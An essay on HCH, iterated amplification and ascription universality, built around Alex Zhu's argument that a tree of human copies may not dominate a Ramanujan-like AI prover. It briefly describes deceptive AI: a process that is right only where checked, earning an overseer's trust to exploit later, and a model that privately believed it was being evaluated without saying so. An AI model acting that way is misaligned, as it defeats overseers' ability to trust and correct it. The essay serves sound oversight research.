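# Can HCH match Ramanujan? A challenge to factored cognition

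## HCH and the argument from Ramanujan

HCH is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In it, a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, proposed it in January 2016 as a precise stand-in for what someone would conclude after far more thinking than one person has time for. Much of his later work rests on the hope that a big enough tree of copies could keep up with a very capable AI, and so supervise it.

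Alex Zhu questioned that hope in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 February 2019. Choy's *A Hidden Genius* describes Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) as an Indian mathematician with no formal training. G. H. Hardy welcomed him to Cambridge in 1914. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and credited his insight to his family goddess. If an AI proved theorems the way he did, by flashes of insight, would the tree of people know everything the AI knew?

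### A tree of people

In HCH, a person, whom Christiano names Hugh, has a machine that takes any question and returns the answer Hugh would give if he had the same machine. This seemingly circular definition expands into a tree, in which Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, until the questions are easy enough to answer directly.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. One branch of it, the question of which design costs less overall, is a good small example. Hugh, at the top, asks three copies of himself one question each: what each design will cost to build, what each will cost to maintain, and how the city should weigh money spent now against money spent later. The copy with the construction question divides it between two more copies. One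 looks for comparable projects and what they cost, and the other works out how the new designs differ from those projects. These two are at the bottom of the tree, so they answer without consulting further copies. The construction copy turns their answers into an estimate and passes it up to the top Hugh, who combines it with the other two replies.

Each copy of Hugh below the top starts fresh, with one question and whatever Hugh already knew, and doesn't know what the whole exercise is for. The third top-level question is also partly about values, since nothing in the accounts settles how much a city ought to care about its future residents. Christiano and colleagues want a human to combine the answers wherever the tree branches because the standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human combines them.

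These trees get large quickly, and nobody plans to run one. If everyone asks ten questions and the tree goes ten levels down, it holds 1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁰ people, or about 11 billion.

Christiano later strengthened the definition so that the copies together could carry out any computation, given enough time. This leaves part of the question open, because a tree of copies could execute an AI's program by hand, one step per copy, and produce exactly the AI's output without any copy understanding why it was true.

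### Iterated amplification

Since nobody can build HCH, Christiano's proposal is to train a model that approximates it. The method is iterated amplification. It starts with a human expert H and a question-answering model X, which is useless at first. H receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and gets X's answer to it. H repeats this a fixed number of times and then answers the original question. The human together with the calls to X makes up a composite system, which Christiano and colleagues write as Amplify^H(X). It is slower than X alone and, with luck, a bit better. X then trains on the composite's answers, so that it learns to produce in one step what took H several consultations. The next round starts from this improved X. (A second model learns to imitate H's own part, the asking and the combining, because no human could sit through every training example.)

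Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, illustrated the cycle with made-up numbers in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019). A human at capability level five trains a fast model that reaches only level four, because imitation loses some capability. The human working with several copies of that model reaches level eight, but slowly. A fast model trained on this slow system reaches level seven. The scheme depends on each amplification gaining more than the next round of training loses.

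One of the experiments in the 2018 paper shows the mechanism well. The task concerns a permutation σ, a rule that shuffles up to 64 items, and the question is where an item x ends up after k shuffles, written σᵏ(x). The only fact available for the asking is the result of a single shuffle. The decomposition is

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra shuffle when the number is odd.

Working out the result of two or three shuffles takes no help from X. Once X has learned to do that, two calls to X are enough for four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Nobody gives X the right answer to a hard question. Across five tasks of this sort, iterated amplification did nearly as well as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions from the expert, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

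To see why HCH is the ideal behind all this, it helps to borrow the notation of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which writes Amp(M) for a human answering questions with access to a model M. Training consists of repeatedly fitting M to imitate Amp(M). If the fit were perfect and the process settled down, the result would satisfy

M = Amp(M).

Christiano defined HCH as a machine that answers as a human would if the human could consult that same machine. Real training stops well short of this. A model that has learned to imitate an unaided human corresponds to a tree with no branches, and each further round of training adds roughly one level of depth.

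The trained model resembles the tree only in its answers. Christiano and colleagues expect it to reach those answers by its own methods, without the tree, perhaps using heuristics that treat a problem as a whole. They see this as an advantage, since splitting an interesting problem into pieces can be a very inefficient way to solve it. But a model with such heuristics starts to look a little like Ramanujan, and the people who trained it may be unable to say what patterns it relies on.

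### What the safety case needs

The factored cognition hypothesis is that a tree of this kind can do any task we care about, even when each member works only briefly. On a podcast in 2019, Shah gave the hard example of people who don't know differential geometry trying to solve the last problem in a textbook on it, with ten minutes each. None of them has time to read the book. Ought, a research organisation, set out to find tasks like this and test whether teams could do them.

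The 2018 experiments are not evidence either way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, because a hand-written algorithm decomposed the tasks, which split cleanly. For real tasks, they argue by analogy with organisations, which often outperform individuals, and add that copies of a model have no office politics. They also argue that if ten copies working together do even ten per cent better than one, that is enough of a signal to train on. I would not rely on this too heavily, since many small improvements can still level off below the skill in question, but it does mean that a clumsy decomposition is not an objection in itself.

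Christiano worries that if the hypothesis fails, supervision could fail too. During training some person or system, the overseer, has to judge what the model does, and an overseer who knows less than the model can be fooled. Shah retold an illustration of Christiano's in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020). A model learning to write novels has a million books to read. It copies plot points and passages from five of them and produces a novel that seems original and excellent. An overseer who does not know what the model did would have to read the million books to find out, but one who knows everything the model knows can see the copying and penalise it.

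So the tree has to match the model's knowledge as well as the quality of its answers. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* calls this requirement ascription universality and holds that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH meets it. The exact definition is much subtler, but roughly, HCH meets the requirement if it can "epistemically dominate" any simpler computation, meaning that someone who had heard everything the computation could fairly be said to believe would still rely on HCH's answer.

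### Zhu's argument

Zhu's post replies to this idea. Zhu knew the programme well and had already written *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views after asking for corrections to earlier drafts. The new post is only a few paragraphs long, and its argument has three premises.

1. If HCH is ascription universal, it must epistemically dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons much as Ramanujan did.
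2. To dominate such a prover, HCH must be able to reproduce the intuitions that generated Ramanujan's results.
3. Explicit verbal breakdowns of reasoning probably cannot reproduce those intuitions, since no mathematician after Ramanujan has reasoned in his style.

If all three hold, HCH is probably not ascription universal, and Christiano's safety case loses its main support. Zhu presents this as a reason for scepticism, not as a refutation.

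The first premise is true almost by definition, because universality covers every computation simpler than the tree, and a theorem-prover is a computation. However, the prover must be small enough for the tree in question. If it were too large for any tree that anyone could approximate, the problem would be one of scale, not of intuition in particular.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is also the one Zhu is least sure of; he says he understands it "perhaps erroneously". His doubt is reasonable, because people often know what an expert knows without being able to think as the expert does. A doctor who trusts a blood test, for example, knows what it reveals but could not do the chemistry. Similarly, if HCH could study the prover's record or inner workings to learn what the prover believes and how far to rely on it, HCH might never need a Ramanujan-like flash of insight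 of its own.

Zhu gives two reasons for the third premise. He has no intuition for why talking a problem through in pieces should produce what Ramanujan's mind produced, and Ramanujan has had no successors. Bollobás (2016) agrees on the second point, writing in *The man who taught infinity* that there has been "no one remotely like" Ramanujan in the history of mathematics. But Bollobás adds that with a good university education and a good teacher, Ramanujan would have been a great mathematician about whom nobody made a film, so some of what made him singular was how he came to mathematics.

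The lack of a successor to Ramanujan is weak evidence about HCH. It shows that individual mathematicians, each with one lifetime, a career to look after and no special reason to copy Ramanujan's habits, did not end up thinking like him. Nobody has run the experiment with billions of patient copies. Zhu makes a better version of the point in a parenthesis, where he says that he also sees no reason why verbal breakdowns should replicate the reasoning of *any* mathematician since Ramanujan. This version doesn't need Ramanujan to be unique. If verbal breakdowns can't reproduce ordinary mathematical hunches, then a theorem-prover with ordinary hunches is a sufficient counterexample, and Ramanujan only makes the gap easier to see.

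Zhu also concedes that verbal reasoning is adequate for *verifying* Ramanujan's results, and points out that later mathematicians have verified most of them. This might be enough for someone who only wants true theorems, since a tree that can check every proof doesn't need to know where the conjecture came from. Domination requires more, because it covers what the prover believes before any proof exists. If the prover is nearly certain of an identity for reasons it cannot explain, and HCH has searched for a proof and found none, then for the moment HCH knows less than the prover, even though it can check any proof that turns up. Mathematics is also the most favorable case for the concession, since most of what an overseer would want to know about an AI, such as whether its novel is original, does not come with a proof to check.

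### From Zhu's post to the podcast

Shah's weekly Alignment Newsletter linked to the short post on 11 March 2019, a little over two weeks after it appeared. Shah's long review of the field linked to it in January 2020, and a comment on a post about breaking down problems did so in August 2022.

The argument's best-known restatement came in the April 2020 podcast episode that Shah recorded with Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper. Shah called Ramanujan a "key intuition against" the factored cognition hypothesis. Ramanujan heard a difficult puzzle about house numbers on a street and had the answer at once. When people asked how, he could say only that he had asked himself what the answer should be. Shah said this did "not sound very decomposable", and he thought such flashes of insight would be the hard cases for the hypothesis.

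Shah's objection differs slightly from Zhu's. Zhu asked whether a tree could know what a Ramanujan-like AI knows, which is a question about oversight, while Shah asked whether a tree could do what Ramanujan did. A tree that understood an AI's insights well enough to trust them, but could never have come up with them, might pass Zhu's test and fail Shah's.

Shah thought the tree might still match Ramanujan, either by trying an enormous number of possibilities or by discovering intuitions that work in practice and trusting them for that reason alone. Shlegeris rejected the first route. He thought a huge tree helps only when its size comes from inefficiency, because a trained model can then learn to do the same work with much less computation. If a problem requires an exponential search, training will not remove that requirement. Shah replied that a flash of intuition shows that a more efficient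 method exists, but that whether training would find it was an open question.

I think Shah is right about the first half of that. Ramanujan's brain had only a human brain's compute, so a method that needs little compute existed. But this is less reassuring on Zhu's question, because if training did find the shortcut, the model would have an insight that the tree could match only by slow search, and the overseer would again need some way to find out what that insight was.

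Neither Shlegeris nor Shah was confident in the hypothesis as a whole. Shlegeris put the chance of it basically working out at 30 to 50 per cent, and Shah said that after a day's thought his estimate might be anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent. In *Intuition*, Rafael Harth later quoted Shah's passage as the argument from intuition against factored cognition, and began his reply by asking what people mean by intuition.

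## What it takes to know everything another reasoner knows

Under Christiano's definition of epistemic domination, HCH doesn't have to reproduce Ramanujan's intuitions to dominate a prover that has them, contrary to Zhu's second premise. The definition is still hard to meet, and the hardest part may be meeting it with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Ascribing beliefs

The definition compares a question-answering system A, here HCH, with a computation C, here the theorem-prover. It treats A's answers as its beliefs. If someone asks A whether there are infinitely many twin primes and it answers "probably", then that is what A believes. This would give the wrong beliefs for a system that answered dishonestly, but it suits an overseer, who can only use what A will tell them.

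C is harder, because it may not answer questions at all. *Towards formalizing universality* lists several ways to read beliefs into a computation. Given a chess program, we can assume that it is trying to win and work out what it would have to believe for its moves to make sense, perhaps that a pawn is worth three tempi. If a program returns 1 for the number 113327, and would have returned 0 had that number been composite, we can credit it with knowing that 113327 is prime. (Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make "would have" precise here, since the number could not have been composite.)

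We can also ascribe beliefs to one part of a program, which matters for Ramanujan. A prover might announce only theorems with complete proofs but contain a component that ranks unproved identities by how promising they look. Those rankings count as beliefs too, and A has to keep up with them. A prover that searched through proofs at random would have no such component, and anyone who had read its proofs would know everything it knew.

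One commenter objected that behaviour alone can't settle what a system believes, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and irrationality. Christiano's definition doesn't need a single right answer, because it requires A to do at least as well as the beliefs that *any* reasonable procedure ascribes to C. As he acknowledges, "reasonable" is the loosest word in the definition, but the idea is that C, not the interpretation, must have done the hard reasoning. For example, it would be cheating to credit a pocket calculator with a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by using a codebook that translates its display into one. Silly ascriptions do little harm anyway, because A can easily do better than beliefs that no real reasoning supports.

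### The condition

No real system A could be more accurate than another system C about everything, so that is too strict a test of whether A is better informed. Even learning a true fact makes some of a person's beliefs less accurate. If a card is the queen of clubs and you learn only that it is a face card, your probability that it is the king of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/12.

Christiano therefore compares A and C from the point of view of an observer, who might be the person deciding whether to rely on A. A dominates C, for that observer, if

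E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

for every X and every suitable Φ. The symbols mean the following.

- X is any quantity with a bounded range. For a conjecture, X is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
- E1 is the whole table of A's estimates, so E1[X] is A's estimate of X.
- E2 is the corresponding table for C, under some reasonable ascription.
- Φ(E1, E2) is a fact about the two tables that the observer might learn.
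- E is the observer's own expectation, and the upright bar means "given".

The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning the fact. The right side is what the observer, after learning the same fact, expects A's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, nothing the observer could learn about C's beliefs would give them a reason to depart from A's estimate.

Suppose A has examined a conjecture and gives it a probability of 0.5, while the estimate implied by a prover with an excellent record on such conjectures is 0.95. Let Φ be the fact that A's estimate is close to 0.5 and the prover's is close to 0.95. The right side is then about 0.5. But an observer who knows the prover's record will lean towards the prover's estimate, which makes the left side perhaps 0.9, so A does not dominate. If A had studied the record and moved to 0.9 by itself, the two sides would match.

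A can disagree with the prover. If A has found a counterexample and gives the conjecture a probability of 0.01, the observer will side with A however confident the prover is, so the disagreement doesn't prevent domination.

Christiano wants Φ to be simple to define and "open in the product topology", which roughly means that it concerns a limited number of entries in the tables and leaves some tolerance around each. Without the tolerance, paradoxes arise. For example, let X be the claim "A gives this claim a probability below one half". X is true if A's probability for it is below one half and false otherwise, so an observer who learned the exact probability could never agree with it. Christiano thinks some such tolerance is the minimum needed to avoid this, but he isn't sure the condition as a whole is exactly right.

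Domination also depends on how a system reaches its beliefs. An observer may trust an estimate that comes from a long calculation but distrust the same number if a programmer typed it in. So reciting Ramanujan's identities from a list would not be enough for a tree to dominate him.

Because the definition depends on an observer, A must know everything the observer knows. If the observer has just thought of a random number, A does not meet the definition. Christiano considers this a defect and would prefer a definition based on justified belief, but he sees no way to get one, given how long philosophers have worked on similar problems. The current definition supports only conclusions like "the engineers believe that their AI serves its users well", and the users may not share the engineers' beliefs.

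No single A can dominate every computation C, because there is always a more sophisticated C. Ascription universality is therefore a property of a family, A[C], whose members grow with the computation they have to dominate. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on C's complexity. In the practical version, A also gets C as a hint. For example, HCH might read a transcript of the prover's run, consult the examples it was trained on, or use tools that show its internal workings.

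None of this refutes Zhu's first premise. But his argument looks strongest against a tree that sees only the theorems the prover announces, and in the practical version the tree sees much more. Even so, Christiano thought none of the designs he listed was plausibly universal without another mechanism.

### Trusting an intuition because it works

Christiano discussed Ramanujan in a March 2019 exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent critic of his proposals. He wrote that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". HCH doesn't have to share Ramanujan's intuition or explain it. It has to do more only when the intuition also reflects other facts about the world that nobody can test against the track record that led us to trust it. For instance, mathematicians might check a hundred of Ramanujan's identities and come to trust the intuition behind them, while the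 same intuition also suggests claims they can't check.

Even then, HCH can reason from a process's track record. The tree can ask one of its members whether the process has produced true statements in the past, as it would ask any other question. This example uses made-up prior probabilities to show how the reasoning might go after 20 correct results.

| Hypothesis about the prover | Prior | Chance of 20 correct results | Posterior |
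|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Right only where someone can check | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Right half the time | 0.50 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |

The prover's record of correct results almost rules out that it is guessing. But the record can't distinguish a prover that is always right from one that is right only where someone can check, because both would produce the same record. The odds between these two possibilities were 4 to 1 before the checking began and are still 4 to 1, and another thousand correct results wouldn't change them.

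Suppose the prover announces an identity that nobody can check. If its uncheckable claims are true only half the time under the less favorable hypothesis, HCH should give the identity a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. An observer with the same priors and no further information would also give it 0.9, so HCH meets Christiano's condition on this identity without a flash of insight, even if the prover's own probability is 0.99.

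So the second premise, as Zhu stated it, is false. HCH has to learn what the prover's intuitions reveal and how far to rely on them, and for some intuitions a good track record is enough.

Dai was uneasy about the doubt that remains. On Christiano's account, HCH may trust the prover as long as "always right" was the likelier hypothesis to begin with, so the probability of "right only where I can check" could be almost 50 per cent. An iterated scheme might have to rely on such judgements many times. Even at the table's much lower figure of 20 per cent, if a scheme depended on ten processes, each with an independent chance of being unsound, the chance that all ten were sound would be only about 11 per cent.

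Christiano asked where the 50 per cent had come from, since the hypothesis with the extra clause is more complicated and should start with a much lower probability. He also answered that a process that is right only where someone checks is probably not a catastrophe. It becomes one if the process is optimising against its overseer, producing true statements to earn trust that it will later exploit. In that case the process is doing something that its output doesn't show, and HCH can dominate it only by knowing about that.

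This is a reasonable place to draw the line for safety, though it does not refute Dai's arithmetic as a point about reliability. It also makes the track record much less useful in the case that matters most, because a deceptive process would make sure its record was excellent. As far as anyone knows, Ramanujan was not gaining Hardy's trust so that Hardy would later accept a false theorem. With a trained model, the overseer would have to check for deception by examining the model's internal workings.

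### When there is no short argument

*Towards formalizing universality* gives an example of "alien reasoning" that shows what looking inside might involve. Suppose a search over many programs finds one that is good at forecasting whether the stock market will rise today. The program fills in a square table of numbers, with a row and a column for each of many yes-or-no properties of the world. If the number where row *i* meets column *j* were the probability that properties *i* and *j* both hold, the table would have to obey certain rules. For example, if *i* and *j* together imply *k*, then "*i* and *j*" can't be more probable than "*i* and *k*". Among the tables that satisfy rules of this kind, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a standard single-number summary of a table, and reads its forecast from the corner.

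There is an argument for why tables chosen in this way should tend to be accurate, but Christiano doesn't think a universal reasoner could count on having it. Finding the argument is a separate problem from finding the program, and might be much harder. An explanation that a person could follow might also be far longer than the program. And some methods that work well may have no neat argument behind them.

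So HCH has to start from the program's success. It can easily learn that the forecasts are good. The rest of the table is harder to use, because it contains beliefs about many other properties and HCH has to work out what each row stands for. Christiano calls a guess about what a row stands for a bridging hypothesis. The same problem comes up with a program that predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only someone who can find them among the atoms can use it.

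Christiano hopes that the right bridging hypothesis would stand out because it explains two things at once. If the rows stand for certain properties, and the world tends to look like the tables the program favors, then it is unsurprising that the program's rules match what we know about those properties and that its forecasts come true. A rival explanation would have to account for these separately. He calls the discussion "pretty speculative", and he had no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning to apply to it.

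The table for a prover like Ramanujan would be similar. Checking the prover's theorems shows that its final output is good, but whatever makes one identity look more promising to it than another is in the other rows.

### The cost of understanding

An overseer that needed a million times the computation of the model it oversees would be of little use. Christiano's definition doesn't fix how much larger than C the tree may be, but he is mainly interested in an A[C] that is only slightly more powerful. When asked in the comments to be more exact, he wrote that he was aiming for HCH with a budget of *kN* to dominate HCH with a budget of *N*, for some constant *k* greater than 1. He stated this for two idealised variants. In one, a perfect search replaces ordinary human answers. In the other, the larger tree also gets advice, a string of text that a perfect search has selected as the most informative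 for the question.

It matters a great deal that *k* is constant. If *k* is 3, a tree with a budget of 3 million can dominate a computation that used 1 million steps, and a tree with a budget of 9 million can dominate that one. If the cost instead grows with the square of *N*, the same two stages take a trillion steps and then a trillion trillion.

Dai couldn't see why the budget should stay so low. In the comments on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, he guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the prover to learn how and why it worked, and then reproduce the same kind of reasoning. He thought this was possible in principle. But the algorithms might be opaque and convoluted, and explaining them might require new theory, so the budget could grow faster than linearly in *N*, or even faster than any polynomial in *N*. For a Ramanujan-like prover, HCH might first need a good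 theory of logical uncertainty, that is, of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. It would then have to recognise that the prover was using some approximation to that theory to guide its search.

Part of the work is cheap, since executing the prover's program by hand has a roughly constant cost per step, and a budget of *kN* easily covers it. Dai's objection concerns the cost of saying what those steps mean, and no one has a general bound on that. It might be small for one prover and enormous for another of the same size. (Whether members of the tree could learn a new theory at all is a further difficulty.)

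In a second comment, Dai argued that an overseer who understood everything a model was doing during training would in effect be programming it by hand. Most machine learning starts with random settings and adjusts the model in many small steps. This would be an odd way to write a program, and ordinary programming methods would probably be faster.

Nobody confirmed or denied this, so on 20 March Dai wrote a separate post about it and drew a bleaker conclusion. If iterated amplification is a highly constrained form of manual programming, it is unlikely to compete with AIs that can write other AIs in any way. Those AIs, in turn, presumably can't compete with machine learning without any safety constraints, or else machine learning wouldn't be the standard that everyone is trying to meet.

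In reply, Christiano distinguished having all the knowledge a model contains from understanding everything the model does. His example was linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight-line formula to data. Someone with a table of house sizes and prices can run a regression much faster than they could work out a good formula by hand. Yet the regression probably contains no knowledge about houses that the person lacks. It spares them the work of finding the numbers, and they can still fully understand the result.

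The example does break the link between full knowledge and hand-programming. However, it is about as favourable as an example could be, since the formula has only a few numbers and each has an obvious meaning. It gives no reason to think that full knowledge is as easy to get when a prover's internal quantities have no names. Dai had also wondered whether the overseer need only understand enough to rule out malign behaviour. Christiano didn't accept this easier standard, because he thought the overseer must know which facts the model knows, whether or not they relate to malice.

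Another commenter suggested a weaker scheme, in which HCH refuses to use any computation that it can't understand within *kN* steps. The commenter doubted that Christiano had this in mind, but the scheme would be safe even if Dai were right about how many steps understanding takes. However, HCH would probably have to reject the Ramanujan-like prover, and a developer using the scheme would then lose theorems that a less careful competitor would keep.

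### Reading what the model knows

In December 2021 Christiano, with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, posed a narrower version of the problem, called "eliciting latent knowledge". Their example is a model that predicts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, the footage will look normal, but the model may have represented the theft internally to predict the footage. The task is to train a second model, the reporter, to use the first model's internal state to answer honestly whether the diamond is still there.

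The developers can only train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. One reporter might translate what the model knows, while another might work out what a human watching the footage would believe and report that instead. The two give the same answers throughout training and differ only when the human is fooled. This is the 4-to-1 problem again, except that the developers can hope to change the odds by how they train the reporter. Christiano and his co-authors considered a series of proposals and found a way each could fail.

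Dai's picture of complete reverse engineering resembles Anthropic's years-long effort to break neural networks down into components that people could interpret. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from this aim and towards safety work that can produce benefits within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe as a pivot away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". This gives some support to Dai's guess about how much work reverse engineering would take, although the two teams are far smaller than a tree of billions.

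The need for such methods has since grown. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When it does so, an overseer who reads only what the model writes is in roughly the same position as the people who asked Ramanujan how he got his results.

Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Recovery fails if the description leaves out too much, so the pair learn to produce informative descriptions. When the researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its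 release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Detecting this is very useful, because a model that can tell when it is being tested could be right only where someone checks.

These descriptions are a start on Christiano's bridging problem, but they fall well short of domination. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

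*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a more hopeful view of reverse engineering. It argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. In the last layer of one well-known image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After some ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, naming the rows of the table may take far less work than Dai feared. HCH would still have to work out what the named rows imply together, and for a prover like Ramanujan that could be most of the mathematics.

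## How Ramanujan reached his results

Zhu's third premise is that explicit verbal reasoning probably can't reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results. His work on partitions is better evidence for this than the famous stories about him, which make the premise seem obvious but give it little support.

### The street puzzle

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* opens with the street puzzle that Shah later mentioned on the podcast. Ramanujan heard it from P. C. Mahalanobis, later a well-known statistician. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to *n*, and the numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The puzzle is to find *n* and *x*, given that the street has from 50 to 500 houses. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, in which fractions are nested within fractions without end, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When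 Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction and had only to ask himself which one.

The algebra is short. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to x(x − 1)/2, and adding *x* itself makes x(x + 1)/2. Since the right side has the same sum as the left, the whole street adds up to x(x − 1)/2 + x(x + 1)/2, which is x². The whole street also adds up to n(n + 1)/2, so

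x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Multiplying both sides by 8 and adding 1 makes the right side a perfect square, (2n + 1)². Rearranged, this is

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

Mathematicians call a² − 2b² = 1 a Pell equation. Here *a* is 2n + 1 and *b* is 2x. Dividing by b² shows that (a/b)² is only slightly more than 2, so a/b has to be very close to √2. The standard source of such fractions is the continued fraction

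√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Cutting it off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. (The others give −1 instead of 1.)

| Fraction a/b | Houses on the street, n | House in question, x |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3363/2378 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

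Only one of these streets has between 50 and 500 houses. It has 288, and the numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706.

A commenter who replied to Zhu thought an experienced mathematician could see the reduction to Pell's equation within 60 seconds, and then get to continued fractions in about 0.2 seconds because the connection is so well known. Continued fractions were also Ramanujan's specialty, so he was an expert recognising a familiar kind of problem. Hardy (1921) wrote in his Royal Society obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, that Ramanujan's formal mastery of continued fractions exceeded that of any mathematician in the world.

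HCH could solve this puzzle without such expertise. The tree could give each of the 451 possible values of *n* to a different copy, who would check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. The general solution takes a few lines of algebra and a textbook entry on Pell's equation.

### The taxicab and the notebooks

Ramanujan also improvised less than it seems in the other famous story. Hardy took taxicab number 1729 to visit Ramanujan, who was ill in Putney, and remarked that the number seemed dull. Ramanujan said it was very interesting, because it is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). The commenter cited Bruce Berndt, a mathematician at the University of Illinois who spent decades proving the results in Ramanujan's notebooks, as saying that Ramanujan had recorded this fact before he came to England. According to *When Ramanujan did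 mathemagic with a taxi number*, Ramanujan had written down properties of 1729 three times.

Hardy then asked about fourth powers. Ramanujan thought for a moment, said he could see no obvious example, and guessed that the first one would be very large. He was right (it is 635,318,657), but he answered as a good mathematician would answer a question he hadn't studied.

The commenter also cited Berndt for the view that Ramanujan's results didn't simply come to him, and that his steps were probably in the notebooks. Berndt did tell Hema Vijay of *The Hindu* that he thought every theorem was "worked out, and not devised in a flash". The claim about the notebooks is harder to accept, because Berndt writes in *The Editing of Ramanujan's Notebooks* that the notebooks state some 3,000 to 4,000 theorems and only rarely hint at a proof.

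Ramanujan's working is missing for ordinary reasons. Paper was expensive, so he calculated on a slate and rubbed it clean with his elbow. At 16 he came across a summary of undergraduate mathematics by a Cambridge tutor named Carr, which numbered its results up to 6165. Wolfram, in *Who Was Ramanujan?*, notes that Ramanujan's letters to Hardy have much the same terse format.

Ramanujan also had a reason to keep quiet about his methods. A professor in London had already warned him about divergent series, sums that grow without limit or never settle on a value. In February 1913 Ramanujan told Hardy that under his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12, and that anyone who heard this would direct him to the lunatic asylum. Mathematicians now have a precise sense in which the equation is correct. In April he wrote that he had had his method for eight years and found nobody to appreciate it. He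 did credit his family goddess, and an acquaintance recalled him describing dreams of scrolls covered in mathematics. But the commenter found nothing in the biography to suggest that the mathematics on the scrolls was new or correct, or that it was the source of his results.

According to Hardy, one of Ramanujan's methods was to work from numerical examples, which he did far more than most modern mathematicians. He found all his congruence properties of partitions this way. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum of whole numbers, ignoring order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. If p(n) is the number of partitions of *n*, then p(4) = 5, p(9) = 30, p(14) = 135 and p(19) = 490. All four are multiples of 5, and Ramanujan proved that the pattern continues forever. A tree of people could produce a table of partitions and look through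 it for patterns like this. Ramanujan wasn't unusually good at the arithmetic. When he and Major MacMahon independently calculated one such table, MacMahon was slightly quicker and more accurate.

However, calculation explains only part of the work. Hardy also credited Ramanujan with a feeling for form and a startling ability to revise his guesses, and wrote that he was "entirely unable" to give a coherent account of how he reached his results. In an interview with Dixit (2024), in *Fifty Golden Years with Ramanujan*, Berndt said that essentially everything in the notebooks now has a proof, but that nobody understands how Ramanujan derived many of the results. The hardest for him are the modular equations of degree seven and above, formulas from the theory of elliptic functions. Berndt has good reasons to believe that Ramanujan worked everything out, but he has spent hours trying to derive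 these equations with tools Ramanujan had, and has no idea how Ramanujan did it.

### A single stroke of insight

The best case for a flash of insight comes from J. E. Littlewood, Hardy's long-time collaborator, who reviewed Ramanujan's collected papers in 1929. The review, which *Littlewood's Miscellany* reprints, tells how Hardy and Ramanujan found a formula for p(n). The partition numbers grow very fast: p(200) is 3,972,999,029,388. The formula is a sum of terms, of which the first and largest is

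(1/(2π√2)) · d/dn [e^(Cλ)/λ], with λ = √(n − 1/24) and C = π√(2/3).

Here d/dn means the rate of change as *n* grows. For n = 200 this first term is too small by only about 36,000. The sum of the first five terms, rounded to the nearest whole number, is exactly p(200).

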